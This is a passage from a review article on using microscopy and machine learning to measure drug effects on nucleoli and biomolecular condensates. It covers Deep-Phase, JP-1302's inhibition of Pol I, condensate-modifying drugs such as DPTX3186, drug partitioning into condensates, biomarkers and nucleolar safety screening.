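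Measuring the rest of the cell can help show whether a drug acts on nucleoli directly. Rotenone poisons mitochondria, but it also changed the number and form of nucleoli, so a researcher who measured only nucleoli might mistake it for a drug that targets them. Von Coburg and colleagues also estimated the concentration at which a drug first changes each part of the cell. Cytochalasin D, which stops actin from assembling, disturbed actin at lower doses than it did the Golgi apparatus, which sorts proteins. The standard method could not show this order because actin and the Golgi shared a channel. By the same reasoning, a drug that changes nucleoli at a much lower dose than it changes other parts of the cell is a better candidate for a direct effect on nucleoli.

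This approach captures less detail within the nucleolus. The RNA dye does not mark separate layers, and eight measurements of number and form are unlikely to distinguish a flower from a cap. Treatment for 48 hours also leaves plenty of time for indirect effects. Whole-cell profiles do not always group drugs by how they work. Rotenone and berberine, which both affect mitochondria, had similar profiles in breast cancer cells, but the two actin drugs, cytochalasin D and latrunculin B, did not form a consistent group.

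Some researchers now try to predict Cell Painting results from gene activity, which would make a microscope unnecessary. Wang, Fan and colleagues generated images of treated cells this way in *Prediction of cellular morphology changes under perturbations with a transcriptome-guided diffusion model* (2025). These images were about as good as real ones for finding drugs that work the same way.

Gene activity, however, predicts the fine structure of the nucleus less well than some broader features of the cell. Paylakhi, Geurgas and colleagues (2026), in *Cellular morphology emerges from polygenic, distributed transcriptional variation*, trained a model on cells treated with drugs or genetic changes and then applied it to stem cells from 100 donors. Ten of the 17 features it predicted well described how mitochondria or the combined actin, Golgi and membrane signal spread out from the center of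 the cell. It did worse on local features such as the shape and texture of the nucleus. The study did not look at nucleolar layers, but its results suggest that close-up images contain information that gene activity cannot easily replace. Missing data can also affect scores based on gene activity, and *A nucleolar stress gene signature enables quantitative scoring across multi-omics contexts* acknowledges this limitation in its own score.

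### Trained classes and unlabeled features

A class that a model was trained to recognize is easy to interpret. If a drug turns most nucleoli into caps, a biologist knows to check Pol I first. But defining the classes and supplying examples can take a lot of work. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Powered High-Content Analysis* describes a network that sorted cells into three classes by DNA damage. The network's developers labeled about 2,000 images per class by hand, then made altered copies to reach 8,000. Such copies help a network handle variations such as rotation, but they add no new cells.

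Unlabeled features don't require a list of shapes, so in principle they could reveal a flower shape that nobody had thought to look for. They also capture whatever else varies between cells, and researchers still have to work out what the features mean. For example, the point-cloud model showed only that cells treated with roscovitine differ from controls. To see how they differ, Vasan and colleagues selected real cells along the line that best separated the two groups, and found changes in the size and number of nucleoli. The model's own reconstructions would have shown this more directly, but the team had accepted lower reconstruction quality to make the features independent of orientation.

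Researchers tend to use labels to test whether features learned without them are meaningful. *Self-supervised pretraining with NuSPIRe unlocks nuclear morphology-driven insights in spatial omics* reports that a network trained without labels separated lung cancer cells treated with etoposide from controls. The researchers present this as detecting senescence, a state in which cells permanently stop dividing, but they assumed that every treated cell was senescent and that no control cell was. The result shows that etoposide changes the nucleus, but its link to senescence depends on that assumption.

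Another approach derives the classes from the data. Vasan and colleagues used a method that finds extreme shapes, called archetypes, and describes every other shape as a blend of them. For nucleoli, they set the number of archetypes to five. Three were single nucleoli of different lengths, one was a large nucleolus with a small companion, and one was a scatter of fragments. In an earlier test on artificial data, six archetypes matched the six rules that had generated the data, but the researchers already knew to choose six. With an unfamiliar set of drugs, the right number would be a guess, and a rare shape might not get its own archetype.

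Another compromise is to learn what familiar cells look like and flag the ones that don't fit. *Deep learning in chromatin organization* lists an early example, CellCognition Explorer (2017), which combines an autoencoder with a novelty detector to find unexpected forms of the nucleus. Deep-Phase revealed the flower shape in a similar way, although it started from trained classes. This approach keeps the existing names for familiar shapes and can still detect new ones, provided they differ enough to lower the scores.

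No published study appears to have compared Deep-Phase directly with any of these methods. Their reported results cannot be ranked against each other, because 86% accuracy on images of single nuclei and seven detected drugs out of 16 measure different things. A fair comparison would use the same cells for every method, with both fibrillarin and nucleophosmin tagged. The cells would receive a Pol I inhibitor, a CDK9 inhibitor or topotecan, and the training set would exclude the topotecan images. The comparison could also include the tag-free methods, since Zorbas and colleagues already take a hologram and a fluorescent image of the same cell.

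## What image-based condensate tests can do for drug development

Đonlić wrote in 2024 that clinical applications were a focus of the nucleolus project, and that the approach could help develop diagnostic tests and treatments. A drug laboratory could use an image-based condensate test to search for new compounds, work out how a compound acts, check whether a drug is working in a patient, or find cells that respond differently from their neighbors. The evidence is much stronger for work on cultured cells than for use in patients.

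### Screening for new compounds

To run a screen, a laboratory adds a different compound to each well of cells, uses a program to score images of the cells, and retests the hits at several doses. A compound has to enter a living cell to register as a hit, and researchers don't need to choose a target in advance. But the screen doesn't reveal why a hit has its effect, as with the two unexpected cap-forming drugs in the Princeton screen.

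*Integrative Chemical Genetics Platform Identifies Condensate Modulators Linked to Neurological Disorders* describes a similar screen for drugs that alter the abnormal condensates found in some brain diseases. The screen used the protein MLF2 as a marker of phase separation that is not tied to one disease, and it found approved drugs that strongly alter condensates. The team also used CRISPR, a gene-editing method, to disable genes across the genome. Losing some genes linked to microcephaly, a condition in which the head is abnormally small, caused harmful condensates to form.

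Machine learning sorted these condensates into two groups. Without the gene *RNF26*, they formed at the membrane around the nucleus, as they do when the nuclear pores are faulty. Without *ZNF335*, a known microcephaly gene, they formed inside the nucleus. Screening drugs and genes with the same marker can suggest how a drug works, because a drug that produces the same picture as a missing gene may act on that gene's product. The Princeton group used this reasoning to compare topotecan with the loss of TOP1. However, a change in MLF2 shows only that a drug has altered a condensate. Further experiments would be needed to find out whether the change helps a diseased nerve cell.

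### Tracing JP-1302 to Pol I

*JP-1302 inhibits RNA polymerase I transcription and induces nucleolar stress* (Saproo, Papadaki and colleagues, 2026) shows how a laboratory can trace a drug's effect on the nucleolus to Pol I, although the project did not start from an image. Chemists had developed JP-1302 to block a receptor that responds to adrenaline, and other researchers later found that it inhibits Pol II at concentrations of several micromolar. Saproo and colleagues noticed that its flat core resembles those of three known Pol I inhibitors. In an existing set of protein measurements, JP-1302 also lowered levels of POLR1A, the Pol I subunit that cells destroy when given BMH-21.

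The team then treated cells with increasing doses. The table shows results from bone cancer cells after three hours, unless it gives a later time.

| Dose | Effect |
|---|---|
| 100 nM | Less precursor rRNA; fibrillarin starts to shift |
| 500 nM | Less new RNA overall |
| 1 µM | Nucleolin forms a ring in every cell |
| 2 µM | Visible caps |
| 3 µM | Topoisomerase II trapped on DNA; signs of DNA damage by 24 hours |
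| 5 µM | Nucleolar layers separate further; many cells die by 24 hours |

Precursor rRNA can fall because cells make less of it or because they destroy it faster. To distinguish these causes, the researchers captured RNA made during a one-hour window. They found less new precursor but normal amounts of two messenger RNAs made by Pol II. Cells that lost POLR1A still made its messenger RNA, and blocking the proteasome, which breaks down proteins, restored POLR1A. The cells were therefore destroying the finished protein. Depleting the adrenaline receptor made no difference, so JP-1302's original target does not explain the effect.

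JP-1302 lowered precursor rRNA at 100 nanomolar but produced obvious caps only at 2 micromolar. A classifier that recognized only fully formed caps could therefore make the drug look about twenty times less potent than it is. One that detected the first shifts in fibrillarin might estimate its potency much more accurately.

A correct first guess about a drug's target can also be incomplete. At higher doses, JP-1302 traps topoisomerase II, which may contribute to cell death. The team tested for trapping only at 3 micromolar, so it may also occur at lower doses. Similarly, CX-5461 entered clinical trials as a selective Pol I inhibitor, and researchers later found that it also acts on topoisomerase II. Saproo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested JP-1302 on purified Pol I machinery, which would show whether it blocks transcription directly.

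### Drugs designed to change condensates

Some drugs are meant to change condensates. Fleming and Schuijers (2026), in *Targeting biomolecular condensates*, call these condensate-modifying drugs, or c-mods. Some dissolve a harmful condensate or stop it from forming. Others harden it, as cyclopamine does to RSV factories, or draw a harmful protein into a condensate where it can't act.

Most conventional drugs fit into a pocket on one protein. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Biomolecular Condensates in Disease*, explain why this approach is poorly suited to condensates. A condensate in a diseased cell may be too stiff or form at too low a concentration. Those properties come from weak attractions among many molecules, so no single pocket controls them. A drug that weakened such attractions in general would probably affect healthy condensates too.

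A drug can still influence the network through one of its members. ET516 binds to one site on the androgen receptor, a protein that drives prostate cancer, and disrupts the condensates the receptor forms. *Targeted Regulation and Treatment Application of Liquid–Liquid Phase Separation in Human Diseases* gives another example, the signaling enzyme SHP2. Cancer mutations hold SHP2 in an open form that condenses, and drugs that keep it closed prevent this.

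Fleming and Schuijers also describe a small synthetic protein that links the molecules inside a condensate. When researchers directed it to the nucleolus, the nucleolus turned from a liquid into a gel, rRNA production stopped and the cells soon died. This suggests that the liquid state of the nucleolus matters for its function, although the added protein may have interfered with rRNA production in some other way. The experiment also shows how dangerous a c-mod could be if it hardened the wrong condensate.

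Images are a natural way to test drugs that alter condensates, but two doses are not enough. Some protein condensates dissolve as salt concentration rises, then form again at even higher concentrations. A drug with a similar effect would produce a dose-response curve that rises and then falls, which the Hill equation cannot describe. For a drug that hardens condensates, a laboratory may also need a photobleaching test.

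### Where drugs collect inside a cell

Drugs spread unevenly through a cell. A drug's partition coefficient, P, is its concentration inside a condensate divided by its concentration outside. Ambadi Thody, Clements and colleagues (2024), in *Small-molecule properties define partitioning into biomolecular condensates*, tested about 1,700 drugs and natural cell chemicals in four artificial condensates. P ranged from about 0.01 to 10,000. In one condensate, the team could reliably measure 1,037 compounds, of which 566 were enriched, 247 were largely excluded and the rest showed little preference.

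A high P does not always mean a proportionally high dose. If condensates fill a fraction φ of a sealed tube and the drug's average concentration is c, the concentration inside them is:

c(in) = P · c / (1 + φ · (P − 1))

If condensates fill 1% of the volume and the drug averages 1 micromolar overall, a drug that is 100 times more concentrated inside them than outside (P = 100) reaches about 50 micromolar inside. Raising P to 10,000 only doubles this to 99 micromolar, because almost all the drug is then in the condensates. In a culture dish, the surrounding liquid can keep supplying more drug.

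The four condensates contained unrelated proteins, yet they tended to attract and exclude the same compounds. Ambadi Thody and colleagues also tested whether 13 strongly enriched compounds would bind to the proteins of one condensate when those proteins were too dilute to condense, and nine showed no measurable binding. The team concluded that condensates, like oil, mostly attract drugs that dissolve poorly in water.

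This makes it harder, though perhaps not impossible, to aim a drug at one condensate. Khambhawala, Rekhi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning molecular determinants of selective small-molecule partitioning across biomolecular condensates*, trained a neural network on the same measurements and applied it to about 1.7 million compounds. The network predicted that most would behave alike in all four condensates, but that about 29,000 (1.7%) would collect in only one. These predictions still need to be confirmed by experiments.

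Cancer research suggests that a drug's location can affect treatment. According to *Biomolecular condensates in lung cancer*, fluorescently labeled cisplatin gathered in condensates of MED1, a protein that helps activate genes. A mutant estrogen receptor bound the breast cancer drug tamoxifen about ten times more weakly inside MED1 condensates, and the drug worked less well. The label may have affected where the cisplatin went, however, because cisplatin is a very small molecule. MIT Biology's *Machine learning helps predict drugs' favorite subcellular haunts* (2023) adds that many weak attachments may hold back a significant share of a drug's molecules.

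An image of condensate shape reflects the consequences of all this because it shows what the drug did in a living cell, but it does not show where the drug is. None of the four artificial condensates was a nucleolus, so these measurements cannot show whether a nucleolar drug works by collecting in the nucleolus.

### Condensate drugs in clinical trials

The most advanced drug designed as a c-mod appears to be DPTX3186, a pill from Boston's Dewpoint Therapeutics. It targets β-catenin, a protein that activates growth genes in many cancers, by drawing it into inactive condensates in the nucleus. Fleming and Schuijers noted that no detailed account of this mechanism had yet appeared.

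Dewpoint Therapeutics (2026) announced on February 4 that the first patient had received DPTX3186. The trial is testing the drug's safety and looking for early signs of benefit in people with advanced solid tumors, mainly stomach cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration has given the drug fast-track and orphan designations, which can ease development but do not show that it works. The Pharma Letter's *Ones to Watch* also lists it as an early-stage drug. According to MedPath's *Dewpoint Therapeutics secures Series D funding to advance novel condensate modulator* (2025), the company hoped to have early evidence of benefit by the end of 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

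*First c-mod enters the clinic with special FDA designations* (2025), on a website that Dewpoint curates, calls DPTX3186 the first drug "intentionally discovered, optimized and developed using a condensate lens". The claim depends on the word "intentionally", because other drugs that affect condensates, such as the RSV drug EDP-938, had already been given to people.

Dewpoint's other drugs are further behind. In April, Dewpoint Therapeutics (2026) was still presenting preclinical data on a compound meant to disrupt condensates associated with the cancer protein MYC. GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases* lists another candidate that targets condensates of the protein TDP-43, for ALS and related conditions. It also mentions a Gates Foundation project in which Dewpoint will build and share an atlas of condensates formed by human papillomavirus.

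### Biomarkers

A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease or of a drug's effect. To use nucleolar shape as a biomarker, doctors would take tissue before and after a dose, and a laboratory would stain the nucleoli and compare their scores. Researchers would then check whether patients whose nucleoli changed were also more likely to improve.

Drug developers already plan to use condensates in this way. Evotec, a research company that works with Dewpoint, says the DPTX3186 program includes biomarkers tailored to the drug's effect on condensates and meant to show early whether the drug is acting. Neither the Princeton release nor the abstract of *Deep Learning of Functional Perturbations from Condensate Morphology* reports a test on patient tissue.

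Using the test on biopsies instead of cells in a dish would be difficult. Pathologists cut tissue into thin slices, so a cap may lie outside the slice. A tumor also contains many kinds of cells. Nucleoli can recover within hours once a drug is gone, so a biopsy taken the next day could miss a strong effect. Blood samples are easier to repeat, but blood cells may not respond as the tumor does.

### Differences between cells

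Princeton University describes the Deep-Phase results as a step toward monitoring drug responses in single cells. Such monitoring could help explain why some cancer cells survive a treatment that kills their neighbors. A laboratory would score every nucleolus, find the cells that still looked normal and film them to see whether they survived.

Measuring a small share of unresponsive cells precisely takes large samples. If 5% of cells keep normal nucleoli, a sample of 200 contains about ten of them, and the 95% interval for the true share runs from roughly 2% to 8%. With 2,000 cells, it narrows to about 4–6%. But more cells don't correct a biased classifier. If the program mislabels 5% of caps as normal, it will report 5% unresponsive cells even when every cell has responded. Testing it on a dish treated with a very high dose of a known drug would help reveal this error.

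The films are necessary because a condensate's shape does not determine whether the cell survives. At 1 micromolar, JP-1302 changed the nucleolus in every bone cancer cell but caused no significant cell death in 24 hours. When the team removed the drug after eight hours, the results were compatible with full recovery. At 5 micromolar, removing the drug did not prevent extensive cell death. A cell with a normal nucleolus may be resistant, or it may respond later.

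### Safety testing

Potapova's screen showed that some anticancer drugs unintentionally damage the nucleolus. Inhibitors of cyclin-dependent kinases did the most damage. According to ecancer, many of these inhibitors failed in clinical trials, and researchers had not fully appreciated their effect on the nucleolus. Potapova said drug developers should consider the possibility of such damage.

A laboratory could estimate a new drug's safety margin by testing it on healthy human cells and dividing the concentration that disturbs their nucleoli by the concentration needed for treatment. For a drug that works at 50 nanomolar, the margin is a hundredfold if nucleoli change only at 5 micromolar, but twofold if they change at 100 nanomolar. If the margin were that small, chemists might look for a safer version before testing the drug on animals.

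Such a test could also catch side effects in drugs for other diseases. *Membraneless organelles in health and disease* describes an imaging screen in which daunorubicin and two other compounds kept TDP-43 from building up in stress granules, condensates that form in stressed cells. Daunorubicin is a cancer drug, and Saproo and colleagues note that cancer drugs often inhibit Pol I. This would probably be an unwanted side effect in a drug for a long-term nerve disease.

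There is still little evidence that nucleolar damage predicts harm in patients. The failed kinase inhibitors affected much else in the cell, and useful cancer drugs such as topotecan also disturb nucleoli. A fair test would take drugs whose safety in people is already known, score their effects on nucleoli without revealing which ones had caused harm, and check whether the scores separated the harmful drugs from the safe ones.

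Drug tests would need to measure more than one marker. JP-1302 slowed the growth of normal fibroblasts at doses similar to those that slowed the most sensitive cancer cells, but it left the fibroblasts' POLR1A levels largely intact. A safety test that measured only POLR1A in fibroblasts could have missed this harm to their growth.

### From cultured cells to a treatment

The fibroblast result is also a reason for caution about JP-1302 as a medicine. Saproo and colleagues found no clear range of doses in culture that harmed cancer cells while sparing normal ones. The drug enters the brain in rodents, which makes it interesting for brain tumors, but they note that this does not prove enough would reach a tumor. They recommend testing it in animals with brain tumors and chemically modifying it to make it more potent and selective.

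A compound found with Deep-Phase would need the same work. Its developers would need to show that it reaches the diseased tissue, stays there long enough and has the same effect in an animal, at a dose the rest of the body can tolerate. Condensates differ between tissues, so an effect in one cell line may not occur in the organ that matters. Most drugs still fail after this work, and Ecancer puts the share that never reach the market at around 90%.

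### Use outside Princeton

Independent laboratories could test Deep-Phase most easily with its code, trained network and images. Neither Princeton's release nor the study's abstract mentions a public version of any of these, or any use of the tool outside the Princeton group. Without these materials, another laboratory could still treat cells with the same kinds of drugs and train its own classifier. That would test the general idea, but not how well Princeton's network handles images from a different microscope.
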